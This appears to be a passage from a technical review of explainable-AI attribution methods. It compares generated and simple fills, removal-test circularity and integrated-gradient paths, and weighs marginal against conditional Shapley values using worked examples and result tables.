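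The same test without fine-tuning indicates how much off-distribution error matters. The rankings of attribution methods with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so the order stayed mostly the same, but the top methods changed. The best methods without fine-tuning were relatives of Grad-CAM, which finds important areas from the network's last convolutional layer. With fine-tuning, the best general-purpose method was a version of Integrated Gradients, though it scored only 0.25 out of 1. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.80.

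Fine-tuning slightly changes the network being explained. The fine-tuned network's probabilities for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network. The two rankings could therefore differ partly because fine-tuning changed what the network uses.

Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence, so an attribution that correctly marks both dogs in a photograph may get little credit. Testing larger deletions would require fine-tuning on them too. Fine-tuning doesn't make the filled patch, which has the dataset's average colour, look any more like part of a photograph.

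## Do generated fills give better explanations than simple ones?

A realistic fill is useful only if it leads to a better attribution, and experiments are divided on whether it does. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) takes the common view that it does, crediting inpainting with "more natural, semantically faithful explanations than naive masking". Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real classifier, so researchers use indirect measures, several of which inherently favour one kind of fill.

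### An inpainter in three image methods

Early evidence favoured generated fills. In 2020, Agarwal and Nguyen changed only the fill in three attribution methods, replacing it with the output of DeepFill, the same inpainting GAN that FIDO uses. Sliding Patch covers one square of 29 by 29 pixels at a time and records how far the class probability falls. LIME removes random combinations of 50 image regions. Both normally fill with grey. The third method, MP2, is a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search and normally fills with blur. It starts with the intact image and removes two more grid cells at a time until the class probability falls to chance.

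Each version was tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 Places365 scenes. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance. Lower is better in every column.

| Method and fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Patch, grey | 41.90% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding Patch, inpainted | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
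| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| MP2, blur | 24.40% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2, inpainted | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |

Inpainting helped in every comparison except LIME on the Saliency Metric, which did not improve. The deletion scores are the stronger evidence, because that test sets removed pixels to zero, which gives the inpainted versions no built-in advantage. Some gains are very small, such as MP2's improvement in localisation, which amounts to about seven photographs out of 2,000.

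Agarwal and Nguyen also looked for the cause. A grey patch lowered the class probability even when it lay outside the box around the object. With patches 53 pixels wide, the average change there was 0.09 for grey and 0.04 for inpainting, so the grey version spread importance over the object's surroundings. For LIME, the classifier labelled about a fifth of 100,000 grey samples as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood, while the labels of the inpainted samples were spread almost evenly. LIME's explanations also varied less between random seeds with inpainting, although grey was more repeatable for birds and medium-sized objects.

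Inpainting may have helped MP2 because it removed more evidence than blurring did, whether or not the result looked realistic. Blurring entire photographs still left an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class, so with blur the search can cover the whole image without reaching its stopping point.

Inpainted MP2 also had a lower localisation error than FIDO, 24.03% against 27.9%. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the deletion objective, because DeepFill learned to fill holes, not to generate a background around an object. But the two methods search for masks in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect.

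### LIME with newer generators

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill, which dates from 2018, with the newer LaMa and called the resulting method LILI. They explained an Inception-v3 classifier's predictions on ImageNet photographs. FID, which measures the distance between sets of real and filled images, uses features from the same type of network.

| Fill in LIME | FID (lower is better) | Saliency Metric (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
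|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of each region | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.637 | 0.723 | 8.7 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.766 | 0.852 | 12.1 |

LaMa has the best FID and the best Saliency Metric. However, DeepFill's explanations score about the same as those from plain patches of colour, even though its images are much further from real ones. FID is therefore a poor guide to explanation quality.

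LaMa's advantage on the Saliency Metric is also uncertain. The test used 100 photographs, and their scores vary by far more than the difference between the methods. Lindl and colleagues report no significance test, and they kept the best score over 20 thresholds for each photograph.

A good inpainter can redraw a removed object if the mask leaves part of it visible. When the mask covered three rose hips but left slivers of their edges, LaMa used the slivers to redraw the fruit. Lindl and colleagues therefore enlarge each removed region by a few pixels. Enlarging it by three pixels gave the best average score, −1.816, but eight pixels gave −1.692, which is worse than no enlargement. They chose among these settings on the same 100 photographs.

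Simple colour fills fail most clearly when they resemble what they replace. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, but LIME did not with any of eight ways of choosing the fill colour.

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) generates a complete new image for every sample, without a mask. One version uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a code and back, to mix the image's code with a random one and decode the result. The other uses a diffusion model to add noise reversibly and then remove it with some randomness. Since every region changes at least slightly, POMELO records how much each one changed and fits LIME's linear model to those amounts.

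Researchers explained a classifier that recognises hair colour in small photographs of celebrities. To check the samples, they measured each one's distance from the training data in a face network's internal features. Real validation images scored 413, where higher means more unusual.

| Samples | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Diffusion, whole image | 415 |
| Diffusion, inpainting | 418 |
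| Mean colour of each region | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Black | 717 |

Faces with blacked-out regions were further from ordinary faces than photographs of unrelated things. The black fill also pushed the classifier towards the label "black hair". But filling each region with its mean colour worked almost as well as using the generators, probably because small regions in a small image lose little when they are filled with a single colour.

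POMELO's explanations overlapped human-drawn masks more than ordinary LIME's did, especially when the flow generated the fills. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not test which pixels the classifier used. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would mark both even if the classifier relied only on the hair. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. The flow took about 5 seconds to make 1,000 samples, compared with 2 for the ordinary fills and 35 for diffusion.

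### Scoring a method with its own fill

Ademi and colleagues also ran removal tests with five fills: black, grey, the region's mean colour, blur and inpainting. Each version of LIME tended to do best when the test used the same fill as the explanation, so the researchers hesitate to draw conclusions from these tests.

The reason is clearest when a method removes one feature at a time and defines the importance of feature i as f(x) minus the output after removing i with a certain fill. A removal test with the same fill first removes the most important feature, which is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other attribution can do better on this first step. The test can confirm that the method calculated importance correctly, but it cannot show that the fill was a good choice.

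*Double Trouble* found this problem in the evidence for Kim and colleagues' method of averaging over BERT's replacements. They had reported that it beat two simple alternatives, zeros and an "unknown word" token, in a removal test that also used BERT. *Double Trouble* added a third alternative, deleting the word and closing the gap, and ran the test both ways on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between two sentences. Lower scores are better.

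| Task | How the test removes words | BERT attribution | Deletion attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentiment | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Logical relation | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Logical relation | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both tasks, which method does better depends on the test. The ranking reversed between tests in the same way on the sentiment task when RoBERTa, a related language model, suggested the words.

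Papillon and colleagues scored each method on their real recordings using that method's own fill. For stretches of electrocardiogram, VAEAC had the best removal score, 0.59 against 0.19 for zeros. But its reconstructions of hidden stretches had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original recordings, so the high score is not evidence of a good fill. On a second measure, which compares the importance of hidden parts with the fall in the output, zeros scored slightly higher than VAEAC, 0.88 against 0.85.

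The removal test in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* avoids this kind of circularity because it repaints patches with Stable Diffusion, which none of the attribution methods it scores uses. A method gets credit only if repainting the patches it marks as important changes the prediction to the classifier's second choice. On VGG, a convolutional network, the average distance between real attribution methods and a random one was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 when the test blurred pixels instead, 0.18 when it deleted them and 0.10 when it used the mean colour.

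Part of this separation comes from how the test weights its scores, not from the generator. When the prediction changes as intended, the test multiplies the score by a weight. The weight is the share of the most important pixels after repainting that were either repainted or already important for the second class. If the random attributions are independent and each selects 10% of the image, the expected weight is only about 0.19. An attribution method that marks similar pixels each time can get a much higher weight. In the paper's ablation, the methods' scores move closer together without the weight.

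In the same paper, 22 people chose between attributions when the paper's test and a simpler one disagreed. They strongly preferred the attribution that the paper's test ranked higher. This shows that the chosen maps look sensible to people, though a faithful map of a badly behaved classifier might not.

For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in the simple tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad did best in the repainting test. This may be because SmoothGrad's scattered pixels cause off-distribution errors in the simple tests, or because the repainting test averages each map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which loses much of the detail in a scattered map.

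### Why BERT did not beat deleting a word

To avoid the circular tests, *Double Trouble* used four other measures. Two were retraining tests, one deleting the most important words and the other replacing them with BERT's suggestions. Deleting the top 10% of words lowered the retrained sentiment classifier's accuracy to 74.6% when the deletion attribution ranked the words and 76.2% when the BERT one did, where lower accuracy means a better attribution. Deleting random words left accuracy at 89.2%. The difference between the two attributions was statistically significant, but the other five comparisons showed no significant difference.

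The third measure was overlap with words that people had marked as important. The deletion attribution scored higher on both tasks and on a third, reading comprehension. For sentiment, its overlap was 0.276, compared with 0.238.

The fourth measure was whether the attributions changed, as they should, when the classifier's last layer was randomised. The sign of a word's importance flipped 71% of the time with deletion and 62% with BERT.

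One cause is that BERT can often guess the missing word. Suppose it gives the original word a probability p, and the classifier's average output over the other candidates is m. The average output after removal is p·f(x) + (1 − p)·m, so the word's importance is

(1 − p) · (f(x) − m).

In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives the removed word "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the importance of "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003, even if the classifier depends on it completely. The published method compares log-odds instead of probabilities, which also gives a value near zero. BERT's first guess was often the original word (about 49% of the time for sentiment, 60% for logical relations and 65% for reading comprehension), usually with a high probability.

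A better language model would make this worse. Zero is the correct conditional attribution for a word that the rest of the sentence determines, as with the electrocardiogram leads, although *Double Trouble* calls this a theoretical flaw. But a zero doesn't help someone who wants to know which words the classifier uses. This effect also explains part of the randomisation result, because no change to the classifier can give "hot" more credit than BERT's predictions allow.

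The other cause is that deleting one word does little damage. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | Sentiment | Logical relation | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted (LIME) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

If a classifier already works well despite the gap left by a removed feature, a generated fill has little off-distribution error to remove. LIME deletes large parts of the input, so generated fills could help more there, although some of the lost accuracy comes from the missing information.

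On the sentiment task, filling LIME's gaps with BERT did make the explanations slightly but consistently better in three kinds of retraining test, whether the tests removed 10, 20 or 30% of the words. The explanations did not match human highlights any better (0.317 against 0.319). This version of LIME used only BERT's most probable word for each gap, so the gain came from more natural text, not from averaging over alternative words.

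### Sequences with a known correct answer

Papillon and colleagues measure error directly. They generate artificial sequences from distributions they know exactly, so they can compute the correct Shapley values for a trained classifier. The error is one minus the correlation between the estimated and correct values. They compare estimates from marginal fills with the correct marginal values, and estimates from conditional fills with the correct conditional values.

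The features can be stretches of time, joints of a moving skeleton, or single joints in single stretches. These are the ranges of average error over the three datasets without a repeating rhythm:

| Fill | Stretches of time | Joints | Joint within a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAEAC | 0.10–0.16 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.20–0.24 |
| Flow matching | 0.29–0.41 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.26–0.32 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.23–0.28 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.14–0.24 |
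| Marginal | 0.28–0.41 | 0.20–0.32 | 0.19–0.24 |
| Draws from the true conditional distribution | 0.19–0.21 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.13–0.20 |

VAEAC, the stronger of the two generators, clearly beats marginal fill when the features are large. Flow matching is no better than marginal fill overall, and neither generator has an advantage when the features are small.

Surprisingly, VAEAC beats the true conditional distribution when the removed features are stretches of time. The benchmark runs the classifier on the average of five fills, but its correct answer uses the exact average. If a generator's fills vary too little, their average can be closer to the exact one than the average of five draws from the true distribution. If this explains the result, the benchmark rewards a lack of variety that would distort v(K).

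The grading also limits the comparison with simple fills, because it measures how accurately each fill computes its own target and doesn't show which target makes the better explanation. On one of these datasets, filling with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the marginal answer, because zero is exactly the average value there. Marginal fill's error of 0.36 on the same data comes from averaging only five random draws. Against the conditional answer, the zero fill had an error of 0.25.

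How the features were grouped mattered more than which generator was used. In one dataset with a walking rhythm, VAEAC's error was 0.87 when features were grouped into stretches of time and 0.22 when they were grouped by joint. Each stretch of time repeats the same information, so the correct attribution values are nearly equal and there is almost no ranking to recover.

### Generated starting points and paths

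Some methods use a generator without masking anything. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a starting image x₀ to the input x and adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel on the way. For a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, pixel i receives

∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The credits always sum to f(x) − f(x₀), so the starting point x₀ fixes the total and the path only affects how it is split among the features. For example, if f = x1·x2 and the input moves from (0,0) to (1,1), a straight line gives each feature 0.5. Raising x1 first and then x2 gives all the credit to x2.

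The usual starting point is a black image, so black pixels get no credit even when they matter. Newer methods run a flow or diffusion model backwards to turn the photograph into noise, then follow the model's curved path back. These methods change both the starting point and the path, so an improvement could come from either change.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separated the two. They first straightened the generated path, then swapped the starting points between photographs, and finally replaced the generated noise with ordinary random noise. They used photographs from ImageNet, of pets and of flowers, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Nine metrics gave 48 significance tests for each comparison:

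| Comparison | Generator | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path or curved path | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight path or curved path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Swapped start or own start | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Swapped start or own start | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Random noise or full generated method | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Random noise or full generated method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

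Neither the curved path nor a starting point made for each photograph helped consistently, though the flow's curved path beat the straight one on one metric, monotonicity correlation, in all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

In Kavak and Wachinger's removal test, Deletion AUC, lower scores are better. The diffusion version averaged 0.1555, the flow version 0.1364, a single random start 0.1269 and an average over 16 random starts 0.0901. The black starting image scored 0.2636. The single start is the fairer comparison with the generators, because 16 starts need 16 times as many gradient calculations. Kavak and Wachinger did not test an average over 16 generated starts.

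Their removal tests fill pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which they say avoids off-distribution artefacts, but Jain and colleagues found strong bias with that fill in an ordinary ResNet-50. The mean colour is also close to the average of the random noise, so the tests could favour noise over a black starting image. That similarity cannot easily explain why random noise matches the generators, since the generators start from similar noise. Measures that don't remove pixels agree with the main result. The highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 80.6% of images with one random start, 79.2% with the flow and 75.3% with diffusion.

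These experiments show that a gain credited to a generator can come from a simpler change made at the same time. They concern paths, not masks, so they do not show that conditional fills are unnecessary. A generated starting point may still be useful when its content matters. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) generates a healthy version of a medical image and uses it as the starting point, so the attribution explains how the patient's image differs from a healthy one, which starting from random noise cannot do.

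### Switching off activations instead

Another option is to use no fill. A vision transformer can drop patches, and *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) approximates this for convolutional networks by switching off internal values that come from the removed region. Its algorithm, ConvAD, passes the mask through the network alongside the image. After each convolution, it computes the share of each value's inputs that the mask keeps, and sets the value to zero if that share is at or below a threshold, which was zero in the experiments.

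With a 3-by-3 pixel filter, an output value becomes zero if all nine of its inputs are removed. If three are kept, the value stays, although the other six come from the removed region. Chanchal and colleagues call this leakage. It is worst for scattered masks, which have long borders.

The ConvAD evaluation used three convolutional networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. Each method searched each image for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the prediction. These pixels were then pasted onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds to see how often the class survived. ConvAD's sets did better than those found with constant fills in most cases, with an average advantage of 30–40%. This is a demanding test for ConvAD because plain backgrounds resemble the constant fills it was compared against. When the sets were pasted onto photographs of other classes, the original class survived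 only about 20% of the time, even for sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence.

The choice of fill also changed what the explanations showed. For one photograph of an ibex, ConvAD's set included part of the animal, but the sets found with four constant fills included none of it.

Chanchal and colleagues did not compare ConvAD with generated fills, so it is unclear which works better. ConvAD needs no extra training and cannot redraw an object, but it requires access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks. Setting values to zero may also give the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, especially when most of the image is missing. This could move off-distribution error inside the network instead of removing it.

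### Why the comparisons disagree

The amount removed explains part of the disagreement. BERT helped LIME, which deletes about half the words, but did not help when a method deleted only one. Similarly, in the artificial sequences, VAEAC helped with large features but not with small ones. Size does not explain all of the disagreement, because even a fairly small grey patch in a photograph disturbed the classifier, while a missing word in text usually did not.

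The result also depends on which simple method is used for comparison. Generated fills compare much more favourably with black or grey than with a region's own mean colour. Kim and colleagues did not test plain deletion, which turned out to be the strongest alternative to BERT. Similarly, generated paths did better than a black starting image but not better than random noise.

The answer also depends on which model is being explained. In the Stable Diffusion removal test with VGG, repainting separated real attributions from random ones far better than filling with the mean colour (0.55 against 0.10). With a vision transformer, it was hardly better (0.57 against 0.54). This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that models differ greatly in how well they handle missing regions.

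The tasks also differ in how much the surroundings reveal about the removed part. An inpainter can replace a whole bird with plausible background, which removes the evidence. But BERT puts "hot" back before "air balloons", and LaMa redraws a rose hip from its edge. When the generator can restore the removed part like this, a more accurate generator lowers that part's importance. The explanation then scores worse on measures that reward marking the whole object, or every word a person would mark, but better on a test that uses the same generator.

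## Does staying on the data manifold make an explanation more faithful to the model?

Conditional fill gives almost no credit to a word that BERT can easily guess, even if the classifier depends on it. It can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Both results describe the data correctly but are misleading about the model's computation. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe the data or the model's computation, and they have mostly argued in terms of Shapley values.

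### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and a group K earns v(K), the average output when we keep only K. With d features, a feature's average effect on v over all orders equals

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ],

where the sum runs over every set K that does not contain feature i.

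Shapley values always add up to f(x) − v(∅), the gap between this prediction and the average one. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two features that always change v equally get equal credit. If we also require that a feature's credit in the sum of two games equals the sum of its credits in each, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all these conditions. This uniqueness is much of its appeal, but it holds only for a given v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different choices of v give very different results. In particular, a feature that the model never uses can still change v.

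### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose x1 and x2 are fair coin flips, with values 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. The model returns x1 and ignores x2, and we want to explain its output for the input (1,1).

| Features we keep | v with marginal fill | v with conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

With conditional fill, adding x1 first raises v from 0.5 to 1, and adding it second raises v from 0.9 to 1, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Adding x2 first raises v from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it second doesn't change v, so its Shapley value is 0.2. With marginal fill, the values are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

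Changing x2 never changes the output, so marginal fill accurately reflects what the model computes. Conditional fill accurately reflects what can be predicted from the data, since someone who knows only that x2 is 1 can predict an output of 1 and be right 90% of the time.

As with OR and AND, every combination of x1 and x2 occurs in the data, so a better generator cannot resolve the disagreement. If the coins agree with probability a, conditional fill credits x2 with (a − 0.5)/2, which rises from 0 when the coins are independent to 0.25 when they always agree.

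### The case for conditional fill

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional fill and give two ways to estimate v(K). One uses a variational autoencoder similar to VAEAC to generate fills, then averages the explained model's output over them. The other trains a surrogate, a network g that receives only the kept features, with −1 in place of the rest, and learns to predict the explained model's output on the complete input. Training minimises the average of

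( f(x) − g(x_K) )²

over real inputs x and random sets K. The best possible prediction is the conditional average, so g approaches v(K) without generating a fill, and the explained model runs only on real inputs.

Frye and colleagues compared the methods by this same squared error on four datasets:

| Data | Marginal fill | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
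| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On the drug data, the lowest achievable error could also be computed, and it was 0.0436. The autoencoder closed about half of the gap between marginal fill and this optimum, and the surrogate closed 97% of it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model, although every new model requires a new surrogate. The conditional average has the lowest squared error by definition, so these results show only how well each method estimates it, not whether it is the right target.

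An outlier-detection experiment gives more independent evidence. Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features that normally cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features clustered around the opposite value from the other 15. A detector found these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation had to give the five largest Shapley values to those first five features. Marginal fill failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional fill, using the true distribution, failed far less often.

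Marginal fill failed because it combines features from different points, which turns ordinary points into outliers. An outlier detector responds to this kind of mismatch, so the task is an unusually hard test for marginal fill. The failure is still real, because the explanations did not show the user why the detector had flagged a point.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over people. The conditional values therefore measured how useful each answer was for predicting LSD use, which is a property of the data that a good model shares.

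### The case for marginal fill

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reason from cause and effect, and distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Real characteristics may influence one another, but the numbers influence only the output. Setting the input x2 to 1 does not change the input x1, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, as they do with marginal fill. Observing that x2 is 1 is different because it tells us something about x1.

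The KernelSHAP paper defined its values with conditional fill and used marginal fill as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal fill is the right definition, and that trying to improve on it with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

They tested this on linear models, where they took the true contribution of feature j to be its coefficient times (x_j − its average). Marginal fill came closer to these contributions on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. But in a linear model, marginal Shapley values equal this formula apart from sampling error, so the test favours marginal fill by construction, just as Frye and colleagues' squared error favours conditional fill.

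Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, even though the model ignored them.

They also found that conditional values can depend heavily on how we estimate them. A simple estimate of v(K) averages the model's output over training examples that match the kept features exactly. If no other training example shares any of an input's values, then keeping even one feature leaves only that input to average over. The first feature added in each order then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever the model does.

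A method that generalises between similar examples should avoid this, but Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that Frye and colleagues' surrogate reduces to the exact-match estimate if it minimises its training error completely. Frye and colleagues chose the surrogate's settings by its error on held-out data, which should limit the problem. Yeh and colleagues also object that the autoencoder, like DoRaR's generators, can change the values of the kept features.

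### Copies of a feature

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticise both fills in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Their example for marginal fill is a model whose third input is the product of the other two. Replacing any one input almost always breaks this relationship and causes off-distribution error.

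Their objection to conditional fill is that the credits depend on which features we choose to list. If we add an exact copy of x2 to the coin example, the model still returns x1, so its output doesn't change for any input. But x1 now comes before both copies of x2 in only a third of the orders, so its credit falls from 0.3 to 0.23. The two copies, which the model ignores, receive 0.13 each, or 0.27 together, which is more than x1 receives. As we add more copies, the credit for x1 falls towards 0.1. Marginal fill gives x1 a credit of 0.5 however many copies there are.

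### Two kinds of audit

Chen and colleagues asked in 2020 whether an explanation should be "true to the model or true to the data". According to Yeh and colleagues, Chen's group advised choosing between the two for each application ("pick one's poison").

Checks for discrimination show why one answer cannot serve every purpose, and each camp uses them as an example. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that obeys a rule against using a certain feature. Conditional fill may still give that feature substantial credit, wrongly suggesting that the model broke the rule.

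Frye and colleagues show the opposite danger with a network trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty whenever changing the person's recorded sex changed the output. With marginal fill, sex received zero credit in the new network. Yet the two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, so the new one must have drawn much of the same information from other features. Conditional fill gave similar explanations for both networks.

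The marginal credit of zero is correct if the auditor wants to know whether the network responds to the column for sex. The conditional credit is more informative if the auditor wants to know whether the network's predictions still follow sex, though it does not show whether the network uses sex directly or through stand-ins. Computing both can help, since a large conditional credit with a marginal credit of zero suggests that the network uses stand-ins.

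Marginal credit is also easier to manipulate. A developer can make the credit for a sensitive feature disappear by changing the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur, without changing any real prediction. Yeh and colleagues argue that conditional values can also be manipulated where data are rare but not absent.

### Methods between the two

Some researchers have tried to keep the causal meaning of marginal fill without its unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap. In the setting that Janzing and colleagues consider, it draws marginal fills, discards those outside a region Z of plausible inputs, and averages the rest. In practice, a classifier ĝ estimates whether an input is plausible, and

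v(K) ≈ E[ f · ĝ ] / E[ ĝ ],

with both averages over marginal fills.

Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output by the probability density of the filled input, so the output counts for little where data are rare. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product of the model and the density, not the model itself. In their example, the inputs are two independent standard normal variables and the model is exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model. The product therefore depends only on x2, and x1 gets zero credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

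Applying these definitions to the two coins gives:

| Method | Credit for x1 (used) | Credit for x2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal fill | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional fill | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, if all four combinations count as plausible | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, if only matching coins count as plausible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Density weighting, averaged over marginal fills | 0.135 | 0.11 |

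The density-weighted credits add up to less because they divide up a different quantity. The ignored feature still gets 45% of their total, compared with 40% under conditional fill.

ManifoldShap's attributions depend on where we draw the boundary of Z. In this example, each mismatched combination has a probability of 5%. If Z includes these combinations, x2 gets no attribution, but if Z excludes them, x2 gets as much as x1. A small change in the plausibility threshold can therefore reverse the conclusion about x2, although Taufiq and colleagues report that ManifoldShap is much less sensitive to the feature distribution than other on-manifold methods.

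*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for real-world causal links between features. If x2 influences x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 likely to be 1, and the credits for x1 and x2 are 0.3 and 0.2. If x1 influences x2, or something else influences both, setting x2 doesn't affect x1, and the credits are 0.5 and 0. The user has to know which case applies. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same fill but restricts the order in which features are added. With conditional fill, always adding x1 first gives credits of 0.5 and 0, while always adding x2 first gives 0.1 and 0.4.

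### Redundant or relevant?

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, study a related problem in statistics, where the aim is to explain the true relationship between features and an outcome rather than a trained model. A common measure of importance refits the regression without a feature and records how much the error rises. Another replaces the feature with a conditional fill. Du and colleagues prove that, for squared error, both measure how much the best prediction still varies once we know all the other features. A feature that the others predict well therefore gets almost no importance, even if the outcome depends on it directly.

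Their alternative converts the features into independent ones, measures the importance of those, and assigns that importance back to the original features. For comparison with the coins, suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the same as for coins that agree 90% of the time, and the outcome equals x1. The common measures give x1 an importance of 0.36 and x2 an importance of zero, while the new method gives them 0.68 and 0.32.

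This recovers much of the importance that x1 had lost, but it also gives credit to a feature that has no direct effect on the outcome. Du and colleagues want correlated features to share credit because such features may measure the same signal. Sharing credit is reasonable for two noisy readings of blood pressure, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which column a particular model uses.

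### What analysts made of the variants

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to people who use the explanations. They showed eight kinds of Shapley value to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The interface was the same each time, and participants did not know which variant they were using. For some cases they saw no explanation.

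The table gives odds ratios for three of the variants. A ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation, except in the clarity results, where it means no difference from the average explanation.

| Fill | Correct decisions | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, missing features drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each missing feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
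| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight variants reliably improved participants' decisions. Conditional fill raised participants' confidence the most, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat as a risk because accuracy did not also rise. Drawing each missing feature separately gave the clearest explanations, although it ignores relationships between features and so produces the least realistic combinations of the three methods.

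These ratings suggest that realistic fills have little practical benefit for this kind of work, but they do not show which explanations were faithful, since a clear explanation can be wrong. The conditional variant gave more weight to training examples similar to the case under review and did not use a generator. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out ManifoldShap and causal Shapley values as too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

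### Does a second side help?

A two-sided objective still needs one fill for the kept features and another for the rest, so the same choice arises. In the two-coin example, it can even make the explanation less faithful to the model's computation. The table shows the hybrid objective, v(S) − v(Sᶜ), for each selection S.

| Selection S | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
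| x1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a small penalty for each selected feature, the method selects only x1 under marginal fill. Under conditional fill it selects both x1 and x2, because the generator can use x2 to restore x1 after we delete it. A preservation objective alone would select only x1 with either fill. Adding the deletion objective under conditional fill therefore brings in x2, which the model ignores, much as the explanation of the smile detector had to include the eyes.

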